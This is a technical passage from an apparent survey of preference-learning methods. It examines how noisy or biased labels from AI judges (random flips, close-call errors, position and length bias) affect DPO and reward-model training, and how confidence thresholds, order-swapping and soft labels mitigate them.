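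Rho also proves that the loss changes only a little when the reward model is slightly wrong, but the bound is loose. It contains a constant that grows roughly as e^(4α), where α is the largest absolute reward score. His stress test used a threshold τ of 7, and a margin of 7 requires α to be at least 3.5, which makes the constant at least about 1.2 million. The bound also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so it does not cover systematic bias. Rho caps the weight at 1 when the reward model contradicts a label by more than τ. He tested the cap by reversing the labels on wide-margin pairs that made up 30% of the data. The gradients stayed close to those of ordinary DPO with the cap and grew by orders of magnitude without it. Capped pairs keep their full influence, whereas Luo and colleagues would reduce it.

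Another family of methods changes the target instead of the weights. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) describes a loss of the form −log σ(u − γ₀), where γ₀ is an offset that the implicit margin u must exceed before the gradient falls below half its maximum. The offset can vary by pair. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets it using judgments of which of two preferences is stronger, which annotators may find easier to give than numerical scores. With an offset of zero, these losses reduce to ordinary DPO, so a tie still trains as a full-strength hard label.

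The table compares the methods on two pairs that an AI judge has labelled once, with margins of 0.41 and 2. "First push" is the strength of the upward push on u at the first training step, and "stops at" is the value of u where that push ends. Margin-Adaptive DPO has c = 4 on both pairs because both margins are far below 7.

| Method | First push, m = 0.41 | Stops at | First push, m = 2 | Stops at |
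|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.50 | never | 0.50 | never |
| 0.8 threshold | 0 (dropped) | n/a | 0.50 | never |
| Confidence weighting | 0.10 | never | 0.38 | never |
| Soft label (margin matching, γ = 1) | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Conservative DPO, 0.1 smoothing | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Margin-Adaptive DPO, c = 4 | 0.70 | never | 0.57 | never |
| Offset equal to m | 0.60 | never | 0.88 | never |

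Conservative DPO stops at the same point for both pairs, and for the close pair that point is more than five times the judge's margin. A developer can also combine a hard filter with soft labels. Training on the pairs that pass the threshold then stops at the judge's margin, but the policy learns nothing from the judge about close pairs.

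## Experiments that add known noise to the labels

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a real preference dataset are wrong, so researchers cannot use that data alone to measure directly how much wrong labels harm a policy or how much of that harm a filter prevents. They can measure both by adding known errors to the labels. Gao and colleagues at Google borrowed this approach from robotics and published the main controlled study for language models in April 2024.

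### Three kinds of planted error

Gao and colleagues trained a policy of 770 million parameters (T5-Large) on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying to users in a dialogue. For each task they also trained a reward model of 11 billion parameters on human preference pairs. This became the gold reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. They then produced wrong labels in three ways:

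- **Random flips** reverse every label with the same probability, however far apart the two answers are. They stand for slips and careless mistakes.
- **Close-call errors** depend on the gap d between the two gold scores. The simulated judge picks the first answer with probability σ(d/γ), so a near-tie is almost a coin toss and a wide gap is rarely reversed. Raising γ adds noise. This is a common model of human inconsistency.
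- **Scoring errors** come from adding a random number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation δ, to each answer's gold score. The judge then picks the higher total. This imitates a reward model that has learned people's preferences imperfectly, which makes it the closest of the three to a weak annotator.

Gao and colleagues raised γ or δ in small steps until the share of wrong labels in a sample of 1,000 examples reached the target. At every target from 5 to 45%, on both tasks, the required δ was 1.6 to 1.8 times the required γ, as one would expect if close-call and scoring errors occur at nearly the same rate at each margin. This suggests that the two kinds of error are almost the same, so the study mostly compares errors that don't depend on the margin with errors that become rarer as it widens.

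The outcome measure was the win rate, the share of held-out prompts on which the gold reward model scored the policy's answer after DPO above its answer before DPO. A win rate of 50% means no improvement on this measure.

### What wrong labels cost

Gao and colleagues found that below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the policy still beat its starting point on more than half the prompts. At 50%, where labels carry no information, the win rate fell below half.

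The curve probably steepens because wrong labels cancel right ones. When a share ε of the labels is wrong, the surplus of right labels is 1 − 2ε. Going from 0 to 10% noise reduces this surplus from 1 to 0.8, and the policy can still learn the direction of the preference by averaging over many pairs. Going from 40 to 50% reduces it from 0.2 to 0.

The three kinds of error did similar harm at equal noise rates, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of error matters, not the kind. This is a little surprising, since reversing a near-tie should mislead a policy less than reversing a clear win. The experiments had 5 to 10 runs per setting, so they could have missed a small difference.

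A newer experiment gives a similar slope. Luo and colleagues randomly reversed labels in 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them, and compared it with a DPO policy trained on the original labels. Ordinary DPO won 45.9% of the time with 10% of labels reversed, 41.7% with 20%, and 34.5% with 30%, so each additional 10% of reversed labels lowered the win rate by 4 to 7 points. UltraFeedback already contains errors, so the true noise rates were higher.

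Luo and colleagues also tested the two corrections that use a known noise rate. Robust DPO, given the true flip rate, recovered 3.5 to 5.5 points. Conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO at every flip rate.

### What a confidence threshold recovered

Gao and colleagues first tried stronger regularization. Raising β, which keeps the policy closer to its reference, generally did not help. Raising dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, was clearly harmful. Both methods weaken the policy's response to correct labels as well as wrong ones.

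They then filtered the pairs by confidence. With close-call or scoring errors, a threshold of 0.8 improved the policy at every noise rate on both tasks, even though it removed over half the pairs. With random flips, filtering did not help. A threshold of 0.99 made the policy worse for every kind of error.

The noise rate among the pairs left after filtering explains the first two results. Random flips are unrelated to the margin, so Gao and colleagues measured the same noise rate at every threshold, and filtering discarded data without any benefit. The other errors are concentrated in pairs with small margins, so dropping those pairs lowered the noise rate.

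Suppose the gold margins and the judge's errors both follow bell curves centred on zero, and the threshold keeps the 40% of pairs with the widest gold margins, about the share that a threshold of 0.8 kept. By a rough calculation, filtering then cuts a noise rate of 20% to about 5%, but a noise rate of 40% only to about 33%. The smaller reduction can still be valuable because the win rate is most sensitive to noise when the noise rate is high.

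At a threshold of 0.99, the gold margin must exceed 4.6, and few pairs have a margin that large. Gao and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss of data. They did not train on a random subset of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from having fewer pairs and how much from keeping only pairs with large margins.

### The limits of an ideal filter

The study's main limitation is that the confidence used to filter pairs came from the gold reward model, which also defined the true preferences and was used to grade the final policy. A developer who had such a model could simply relabel the data with it. The results therefore show what an ideal filter can do, not what filtering by a weak judge's own margin would achieve. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the simulation that filters this second way.

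The bell-curve example gives some idea of what the repeat would find. In that example, a label is wrong when the gold margin and the judge's margin point in opposite directions. This condition treats the two margins symmetrically, so keeping the top 40% by either margin lowers the noise rate by the same amount. If a judge's errors were independent bell-curve noise, Gao and colleagues' idealization would introduce no error for a filter of this type.

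A fixed threshold is more sensitive to errors, because they widen the judge's margins. With 20% noise in the same example, a threshold of 0.8 on the judge's own margin would keep about half the pairs instead of 40%, and the noise rate would fall to about 7%. With 40% noise, it would keep about 80% of the pairs, and the noise rate would fall only to 38%, compared with 33% under the gold margin. Calibrating the judge would correct the threshold but would not help with errors that many pairs share, such as a preference for long answers.

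Gao and colleagues also did not mix kinds of error, although real data surely contain more than one. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped at random, in addition to scoring errors that affect 20%. The combined noise rate is 26% rather than 30%, because some random flips correct scoring errors. A filter that cuts the scoring errors to 5% leaves a combined rate of 14%, and no threshold can bring it below 10%.

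Gao and colleagues did not replace the pairs they dropped, so a developer who can label new pairs cheaply could probably get a larger gain at 0.8 than they did.

### Filtering by the policy's own disagreement

Several experiments from 2026 use the signed gap of the policy being trained, a signal every developer has. Removing the pairs with the lowest gaps targets suspected mistakes rather than ambiguous pairs.

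In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter on UltraFeedback with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They corrupted 20 or 40% of the training pairs by replacing the chosen answer with a rejected answer to another prompt, and the rejected answer with a chosen answer to another prompt. At each training step, the filter removed the 5 or 10% of pairs with the lowest signed gaps, while a control removed the same number at random. The paper also proposes a filter that drops a pair when its gradient points against the average gradient of the other pairs in the batch.

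The table gives the percentage of clean held-out pairs on which the final policy preferred the correct answer, averaged over five runs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Pairs removed | Clean training labels | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 50.1 | 43.0 |
| Random 10% | 54.2 | 50.2 | 43.3 |
| Lowest signed gap, 5% | 55.6 | 53.5 | 46.8 |
| Lowest signed gap, 10% | 56.5 | 54.4 | 48.6 |
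| Gradient opposes the batch | 56.8 | 55.4 | 52.0 |

Random removal made almost no difference, so the benefit of the other filters comes from which pairs they removed. At 40% corruption, removing 10% of the pairs could lower the noise rate only to 33%, even if every removed pair were corrupted. Jia and colleagues also tried removing 20% and 40% of the pairs in this condition. Removing more pairs by signed gap helped more, but removing more at random did not. The gradient filter had the best result in every column, but its advantage in final accuracy over the 10% signed-gap filter was statistically significant only at 40% corruption.

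These gains may not carry over to the quality of the policy's answers, because they are gains in accuracy at ranking existing answers. That accuracy fell during training even with clean labels, where unfiltered DPO averaged 56.1% over the run but ended at 53.9%. Results on three outside tests of instruction-following were mixed. On one of them, the precise-instructions part of RewardBench 2, the 10% signed-gap filter scored 3 to 6 points below unfiltered DPO in all three conditions. The planted errors are also cruder than a weak judge's mistakes, since both answers in a corrupted pair were written for other prompts.

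Luo and colleagues measured how well a policy's disagreement identifies reversed labels. Their method flagged 30 to 31% of the reversed labels and 11 to 13% of the intact ones. Deleting the flagged pairs in the 20% condition would lower the noise rate only to about 17%. The flags became more accurate with training, with 17 to 42% correct after one pass over the data and 24 to 50% after two, depending on the flip rate.

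Luo and colleagues reduced the influence of flagged pairs instead of deleting them. At every flip rate, the resulting policy beat the one trained by DPO on clean labels, with win rates of 53.4 to 55.1%. Their method also produced a policy that won 52.8% of the time when they reversed no labels, so much of the gain must come from something other than finding the labels they had reversed.

The same signal works much better when the errors fall on clear-cut pairs. In a separate simulation with a simple linear preference model, Luo and colleagues reversed 5 or 10% of the labels, all on pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5. The method found 95% of the reversed labels and wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the clean pairs. Filtering by true margin would instead concentrate these errors. If 5% of all labels are wrong and all of them are among the 40% of pairs the filter keeps, the noise rate rises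 from 5 to 12.5%.

*PLC-DPO* uses a related signal to reverse or neutralize suspect pairs. In a test with 20% corruption, a random corrupted pair looked more suspicious than a random intact one 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The paper also compares PLC-DPO with ROPO, which combines a noise-tolerant loss with repeated filtering. With 5 to 30% of labels reversed at random, ROPO won 55 to 65% of comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels, and PLC-DPO won 62 to 71%. These figures come from single runs on 80 test questions, so gaps of a few points mean little.

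ROPO's results varied widely with the dataset. ROPO won an average of 59.6% of comparisons with ordinary DPO across seven benchmarks and three models trained on UltraFeedback. Its average across all 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark was 46.7%, and in the worst case it won 12.7%.

An experiment in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) adds errors to the ranking of pairs by margin and leaves the labels unchanged. The paper's method, MixDPO, uses the gap between two answers' ratings to separate easy pairs from difficult ones. To imitate a judge with unreliable ratings, the researchers sorted the UltraFeedback pairs by this gap and swapped the last 10% of the easy pairs with the most difficult ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on the result performed comparably to the baseline methods. The swap tests only one moderate, deliberately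 placed error, whereas a weak judge could misplace pairs anywhere in the ranking.

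## Whether margins and order swaps reveal wrong labels

The confidence threshold in Gao and colleagues' simulations worked only when the wrong labels were mostly on pairs with small margins. The experimenters chose where to put those errors, but a developer using a real judge has to find out whether low confidence, or a verdict that changes when the answers swap places, identifies the labels that people would reject.

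### How well confidence ranks the errors

Keeping the most confident N per cent of pairs works if the judge tends to be more confident when it is right. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* by comparing the verdicts of six judges, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, to human preferences on four datasets. They report AUROC, the probability that the judge is more confident on a comparison where it agrees with people than on one where it disagrees. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

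The table gives the range across three of the judges (Mistral-7B, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B) for three confidence measures. The raw probability is the likelihood of the token that names the winner. Simulated Annotators, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2025, prompts the judge five times, each time with example preferences from a different annotator, and averages the results. The learned estimator is a small neural network that Jin and colleagues trained to predict whether the judge will agree with people.

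| Dataset | Raw probability | Simulated Annotators | Learned estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless dialogue) | 0.53–0.55 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.68–0.71 |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 0.58–0.60 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.67–0.71 |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 0.58–0.63 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Chatbot Arena (open conversation) | 0.67–0.75 | 0.68–0.75 | 0.71–0.79 |

Raw confidence separates right labels from wrong ones better than chance in every case, but only barely on HH-RLHF. For a rough calculation of how this affects a filter, suppose that 30% of a judge's labels are wrong and that the confidence scores of its right and wrong verdicts follow two bell curves of equal width. Keeping the most confident 40% of pairs then lowers the noise rate to 28% at an AUROC of 0.53, to 23% at 0.60 and to 13% at 0.75. A developer who filtered HH-RLHF by raw probability would therefore discard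 most of the data and barely lower the noise rate.

AUROC also averages over the whole range of confidence, while a strict filter keeps only the most confident labels. When Llama3-8B judged Chatbot Arena, agreement with people did not rise steadily with the Simulated Annotators threshold, so at some points a stricter filter would have kept labels that agreed less with people. Jin and colleagues found the same kind of failure with GPT-4, for both raw probabilities and Simulated Annotators. Raising a threshold to get cleaner labels is therefore risky without human labels to check it against.

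Calibration is a separate problem from ranking. Dividing every margin by a temperature, as TUR-DPO does, changes what a confidence of 0.85 means but keeps the pairs in the same order, so it cannot improve a poor ranking. Jin and colleagues kept the comparisons on which GPT-4 was at least 85% confident and checked whether 85% of its verdicts matched people's, over 1,000 random splits of the data. That never happened on AlpacaEval or HH-RLHF, and it happened in only 13 to 36% of splits on the other two datasets. The rule kept 71 to 94% of the comparisons, so GPT-4 was usually confident, but it was wrong more often than its confidence implied.

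The learned estimator ranks errors better on every dataset, which suggests that the judge's responses contain more information about its mistakes than a single probability does. But the network was trained on about 3,000 further examples per dataset, and its inputs come from running the judge with every subset of the example preferences. With five examples from each of five annotators, this takes 155 prompts per comparison. A developer with thousands of human preferences from the right domain might do better to train the judge on them.

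Asking the judge to reason before it answers can make the margin harder to use. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how widely judges spread their probability over the possible verdicts. When GPT-4o picked the better of two answers, the average standard deviation (on a scale where the two verdicts are 0 and 1) was 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it. After reasoning, nearly all its probability was on one answer, so a threshold of 0.9 would remove almost no labels. Llama-3.1-8B kept more of its spread, and reasoning raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, from 68.6% to 74.2%. With a small judge, a developer may have to choose between better verdicts and more informative margins.

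### Why the order rule is a margin rule

A simple model shows that the order rule also removes pairs with small margins. Suppose a language-model judge gives answer A log-odds of m over answer B on content alone, with m at least zero, and that showing an answer first adds b to its log-odds. A's log-odds are then m + b when A comes first and m − b when B comes first. The two verdicts differ only if one of these numbers is negative, so a judge with no random error changes its verdict exactly when m is below |b|.

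The table shows this calculation for b = 0.8. The last column applies to a judge that draws each verdict at random from its stated probabilities instead of always choosing the more likely answer.

| m | A's log-odds, A first | A's log-odds, B first | Winner in each order | Average log-odds | Chance that sampled verdicts conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.3 | A, then B | 0.5 | 54% |
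| 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | A, then A | 1.0 | 46% |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | A, then A | 3.0 | 12% |

The order rule drops the first pair and keeps the other two, as would a margin threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.69. The judge's position bias determines this threshold, so the developer can't choose it. With b = 2, the rule drops every pair below a confidence of 0.88. With no position bias, it drops nothing, however bad the labels are. If the judge is calibrated once the bias is removed, a pair that passes just above the 0.8 threshold still has a 31% chance of a wrong label.

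Averaging the log-odds from the two orders cancels the position bias b and recovers the content margin m exactly. Lee and colleagues average the two probabilities instead, which gives nearly the same result. For m = 0.5, the probabilities 0.79 and 0.43 average to 0.61, equivalent to a margin of 0.43. For m = 1, the averaged margin is 0.87. The response that the judge prefers on content always wins, but its margin comes out slightly too small.

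A margin from a single order is much less reliable. The m = 1 pair has a margin of 1.8 if A comes first and 0.2 if B does, so a confidence threshold of 0.7 (a margin of 0.85) keeps it in the first case and drops it in the second. The m = 0.5 pair passes when A comes first. When B comes first, it gets the wrong label, but the threshold removes it. A margin filter on single-order verdicts therefore favours pairs whose preferred answer came first.

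Random error blurs the boundary. If P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the judge picks A in the two orders, the chance that two sampled verdicts conflict is

½ − 2(P₁ − ½)(P₂ − ½).

This exceeds one half exactly when P₁ and P₂ fall on opposite sides of ½, which again means that m is below |b|. But the change at the boundary is gradual. The order rule would keep 46% of pairs like the first in the table and 54% of pairs like the second, and discard 12% of pairs with a margin of 3. A judge that always names the more likely answer has a sharper boundary, though small errors in its log-odds still move pairs across it. Averaging reduces random error but does not remove it. The average is m plus the mean of the two errors, and if the errors are independent, their typical size falls by a factor of about 1.4.

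The model assumes that b is the same for every pair, which is probably false. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve judges against human preferences in seven languages. The average tilt towards the first answer was more than three times as strong for relevance as for naturalness, and at least twice as strong in English, Norwegian and Spanish as in Hindi, Yoruba and French. If b varies, the order rule applies a different threshold to each kind of pair and can drop a pair with a wide margin in one language while keeping a pair with a narrow margin in another.

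### How often verdicts flip

Small judges generally show more position bias. Lee and colleagues labelled pairs with three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and found that the large model preferred the same position in both orders on 18% of examples, the small model on 21% and the extra-small model on 56%. Agreement with people on summaries was 78.0% for the large model, 73.8% for the small and 62.7% for the extra-small.

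Mikhailov and colleagues found that, averaged over their twelve judges, verdicts stayed the same in 64.8% of comparisons when the two responses were swapped. Claude Sonnet 4 kept 87.4% of its verdicts and Qwen2.5-7B only 31.1%. In 19.2% of comparisons, the same position won in both orders (the first in 15.0% and the second in 4.2%). The judges could also declare ties, and in the remaining 16% or so the verdict changed between a tie and a winner. Qwen3-32B changed its verdict in 32% of comparisons even though it favoured neither position overall.

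Reversals were more common in *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), where four open-weight judges compared answers to 194 prompts in both orders. The winner changed with the order in 55.4% of cases. Gemma reversed most often (78.8%), followed by Yi (53.4%), Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%). The paper uses the reversal rate to separate two explanations. A judge with no position bias that picks its preferred answer with probability p, independently in each order, reverses with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. If a judge instead ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q, it reverses with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least one half. The expression above gives the first formula when b = 0 and the second when m = 0.

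Gemma's rate is therefore too high for random error alone. If only position mattered, the rate would imply a q of about 0.88, or a b of about 2. The Llama and Qwen rates are below one half, so these judges must be responding to content to some extent. Their reversals could come from random error or from a milder position bias that decides only some pairs, so a developer cannot tell from a moderate flip rate whether to correct for position or repeat the judgment.

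Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured repetition more directly by asking two small OpenAI models to judge the same 29 pairs 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. The judges were almost perfectly consistent on many questions, but on 28% of the questions they went against the majority more than 20% of the time. High flip rates often occurred where the judge's separate scores for the two answers were nearly equal, as the margin model predicts. But the study also randomized the order of the answers on every trial, so position bias accounts for some of the flips. Even a judge with no random error would divide its verdicts about evenly on a pair whose margin is below |b|.

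Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so flips are probably rarer in ordinary data. On his questions, a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. A developer who uses only two orders and sees only the winners will often mistake random error for a close comparison or miss a close comparison because the two verdicts happened to agree.

Scoring each answer separately removes the effect of answer order, but a language model that grades against a rubric can also be affected by the order of the score options. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, shuffled those options for six open-weight judges. On summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first of five options 27.8% of the time, Gemma-3-27B picked the last 31.4% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to the 20% expected without position bias. A bias that added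 the same amount to every answer's score would cancel in the margin, but this one evidently does not, because changing only the order of the options changed the top-ranked answer on 15 to 41% of prompts.

### Errors that survive both checks

Swapping the order of the answers can only expose errors that depend on the order. Suppose the judge adds 2 to the log-odds of a much longer answer, and the shorter answer is better by 0.5. With a position bonus of b = 0.8, the judge gives the longer answer log-odds of 2.3 in one order and 0.7 in the other. Averaging cancels the position bonus but not the length bonus, so the average margin is 1.5 in favor of the longer answer. Because the judge prefers the longer answer in both orders, the wrong label passes the order rule, and it also passes a confidence threshold of 0.8.

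Real judges seem to have such a length bonus. Ten of the twelve judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study chose the longer answer more often than people did on the same comparisons. On overall quality, the judges chose the longer answer about as often as people did when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 percentage points more often when one answer was at least twice as long. Longer answers also differ in content, so length may not be the only cause.

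The judge's origin is another source of stable error. Awuni and colleagues found that an answer got, on average, 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of its own model family than from the other judges. Much of the effect tracked how predictable the judge found the text. This could matter when the judge is a smaller version of the model that wrote the answers, because its preference for familiar wording would persist when the answers are swapped.

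Asking a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the PRIMEAPE tests, the five highest-scoring judges all gave the same verdict on 8.9% of comparisons where the human annotator disagreed. In most of those cases, the judges picked a winner and the annotator saw a tie. Each comparison had only one annotator, followed by a review, so some of the mistakes may be the annotator's. But the five judges agreed with each other more than with people, and a filter that requires them to agree would keep their shared errors.

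### Dropping, averaging or randomizing the order

Flipped pairs have worse labels than stable ones. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, the judges matched the reference labels on only about half of the flipped pairs. Accuracy on these pairs has to be near 50%, because when a judge reverses its verdict, exactly one of the two verdicts matches the reference. This figure does not rule out a usable preference in the judge's probabilities.

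Wang and colleagues found that a judge's probabilities can help identify the better response even when its verdict changes with the order. Llama-3.1-8B judged RewardBench pairs in both orders and could declare a tie. Combining the verdicts from the two orders gave an accuracy of 56.7%, with ties counting as half right. Averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner gave 73.1%. The two methods differ only where the orders disagree, so the whole gain came from pairs that the order rule would discard. The gain was smaller when the judge could not declare a tie (from 68.9% to 74.2%) and negligible for GPT-4o (from 88.4% to 88.6%).

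However, a recovered winner should not become a full-strength label. Wang and colleagues also measured the squared error between the judge's output and the correct answer, scored as 0 or 1. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.25. Picking a winner from Llama's averaged probabilities gave 0.265, while keeping the average as a number gave 0.222. The average therefore suits soft labels or confidence weights, which give close pairs little influence.

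The clearest evidence on the effect of dropping labels comes from images and may not transfer to text. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, had vision-language models choose the best of three or four generated images for each of 300 prompts, and showed the candidates in three orders. The gain over random choice was the chosen image's human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus the candidates' average rating. A 4-billion-parameter judge gained 0.039 across all the prompts. It gained 0.141 on the 40% of prompts where it chose the same image in every order, and did slightly worse than random on the rest. In a follow-up run that asked for a choice without a ranking, the judge chose the same image in every order on 46% of the prompts, and keeping only those raised the gain from 0.047 to 0.123.

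The same rule was much less useful for an 8-billion-parameter judge that had almost no preference for the first image. Its choices still varied with the order on 43% of prompts, but on those prompts it beat random choice by 0.068, so dropping them would discard mostly good decisions. The flips were also only loosely related to how close the images were in quality. The smaller judge changed its choice on 63% of the prompts whose candidates had the most similar ratings and on 54% of those with the widest range. This suggests that the judge's margins were a poor guide to the differences people saw between the images, though it doesn't contradict the derivation, which concerns the judge's own margins.

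Voting over the three orders raised the smaller judge's gain to 0.065 across all 300 prompts. Requiring unanimity gave a larger gain per prompt on the prompts it kept, but if the developer chose at random on the rest, the overall gain would be about 0.057.

The third option is to show each pair once, in a random order. A pair with a margin below |b| then gets its label from the random order, so position bias becomes noise. Randomizing matters most when an answer's position would otherwise depend on its source. If one model's answers always came first, the bias would systematically favour that model, and the policy would learn its style.

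The table compares the three treatments for a budget of 1,000 judge calls, under the illustrative assumptions that the judge is right on 80% of stable pairs and that averaging gives the right winner on 60% of pairs that flip.

| Treatment | Judge calls per pair | Pairs kept | Position bias left | Result if 20% flip | Result if 55% flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop flipped pairs | 2 | Stable pairs only | None in the winner; close pairs are missing | 400 pairs, 80% right | 225 pairs, 80% right |
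| Average both orders | 2 | All | None if b is constant | 500 pairs, 76% right | 500 pairs, 69% right |
| Randomize the order | 1 | All | Becomes random noise on close pairs | 1,000 pairs, 74% right | 1,000 pairs, 64% right |

With a stable judge, randomizing answer order lowers accuracy by two points and doubles the data, which is worthwhile when judge calls are the main expense. With a judge that flips on more than half its pairs, the noise rate reaches 36%, just below the level at which win rates fell steeply in Gao and colleagues' simulations. When the judge is much smaller than the model that writes the answers, a second call costs little compared with a new pair, so averaging is usually the better use of money.

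If the judge reports only a winner and not probabilities, two conflicting verdicts average to a tie, and the developer has to use the order rule or make more calls. Xu and colleagues found in their rubric experiments that random orders did about as well as exactly balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave. Agreement with human ratings improved mainly for the judges with the strongest position bias, so a developer should measure the flip rate on a few hundred pairs before paying for a correction.

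## Reward models trained on filtered pairs

An audit of a judge shows which labels a filter would remove, but not whether a model trained on the remaining pairs improves. The check that takes the least compute is to train a reward model on the filtered data and measure its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it gives the higher score to the answer labelled better. Published results conflict, mainly because the studies filter by different quantities.

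### How a filtered test set inflates the gain

Close pairs are hard to rank and their labels are often wrong, so almost any reward model scores higher on a test set without them. Suppose half the pairs in a test set are clear and half are close. A reward model trained on all the data agrees with the labels on 85% of the clear pairs and 55% of the close ones, or 70% overall. Another model, trained only on clear pairs, agrees on 86% of the clear pairs and 52% of the close ones, or 69% overall.

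If the developer also removes the close pairs from the test set, the model trained on clear pairs scores 86%. That looks like a 16-point gain over the other model's 70% on the unfiltered test set, though the model trained on clear pairs is slightly worse. Testing both models on the filtered set shrinks the error, but the worse model still scores higher, 86% against 85%. The test pairs therefore need to be an unfiltered random sample.

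### Annotator agreement as a margin

In an early study, *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used human votes instead of an AI judge's scores. They took pairs of Reddit summaries on which several people had voted. For example, one pair split 11 votes to 11, and another 22 to 0. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each, one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with the same spread of agreement as the full data, and one drawn at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four on 1,267 randomly drawn pairs.

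The low-agreement set gave by far the least accurate model, as expected from labels that are close to random. The set with a spread of agreement gave the best model, more accurate than the one from the set with the highest agreement. Gooding and Mansoor plot these accuracies but don't give the numbers, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

They also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model, where 1 means the same order as the experts and 0 means no relation.

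| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The reward model trained on the high-agreement set did best on factual consistency, but it did worse than the model trained on the random set on the other three qualities. All four sets are the same size, so the differences come from the choice of pairs, though some may be chance with only 2,000 pairs per model. Agreement among many voters is a better measure of how close a pair is than one judge's margin, so filtering by a weak annotator's margin would probably give worse results than the high-agreement set did.

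### Filtering human labels by a reward model's margin

Lin and colleagues tested a margin filter on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 human-labelled dialogue pairs. They set aside 40,000 pairs for reinforcement learning and trained a reward model on the rest to serve as the judge. They then ranked the judge's training pairs by its margin, kept between 40 and 90% of them, and trained a new reward model of the same size on the kept pairs, with random subsets as controls. They did this with OpenLLaMA (3 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Mistral (7 billion).

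The margin did pick out unreliable labels. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the largest margins, GPT-4 gave the same verdict every time on more than half, and 83% of those verdicts matched the human label. In the fifth with the smallest margins, it did so on less than 40% of pairs, and where its verdicts were split, it matched the human label less than half the time.

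Yet filtering did not make the reward models more accurate. On 1,000 randomly chosen, unfiltered test pairs, the Llama 2 models trained on filtered and random subsets had similar accuracy at every size. The improvement the paper reports is in "calibrated accuracy", the average of σ of the score difference, which is the accuracy implied by the model's own scores. Larger score differences can raise this figure without changing the ranking of any two answers, so the increase fits the parameter inflation that Deng and colleagues predict from wide-margin training. The increase would be an improvement only if the original model had been underconfident.

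Accuracy may have stayed flat because even the smallest subset contained about 48,000 pairs, and random errors on close pairs partly cancel in a set that large. The filter also ignores the direction of the margin, so it keeps pairs on which the judge strongly disagrees with the human label, and those may include the worst labels. Lin and colleagues still report better policies from the filtered reward models, so accuracy on random pairs may not capture something that matters in reinforcement learning.

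Close pairs alone were a poor training set. When Lin and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest margins instead, accuracy fell below 50%.

### Filtering by training loss

A filter can use the sign of the gap between two responses' reward scores as well as its size. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* trains ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders, then averages each pair's gap (the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's) across the models. An average below zero suggests that the label is wrong, while an average just above zero suggests that the two responses are close in quality.

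Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 17,000 HH-RLHF dialogues and sorted the pairs by how the loss of each pair behaved over repeated passes. They call the half with the lowest average loss "robust", the half with the highest average loss "non-robust", and the half with the most variable loss "ambiguous". The ambiguous half overlaps the other two.

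These groups do not match groups based on the judge margin. The loss depends only on the signed gap, so the robust half contains pairs with wide margins in favour of the label and excludes both close and disputed pairs. A pair whose margin stays near zero throughout training has a steady loss of about 0.69, so it would not count as ambiguous. However, Zhang and colleagues found many pairs in their ambiguous group that people also struggle to tell apart.

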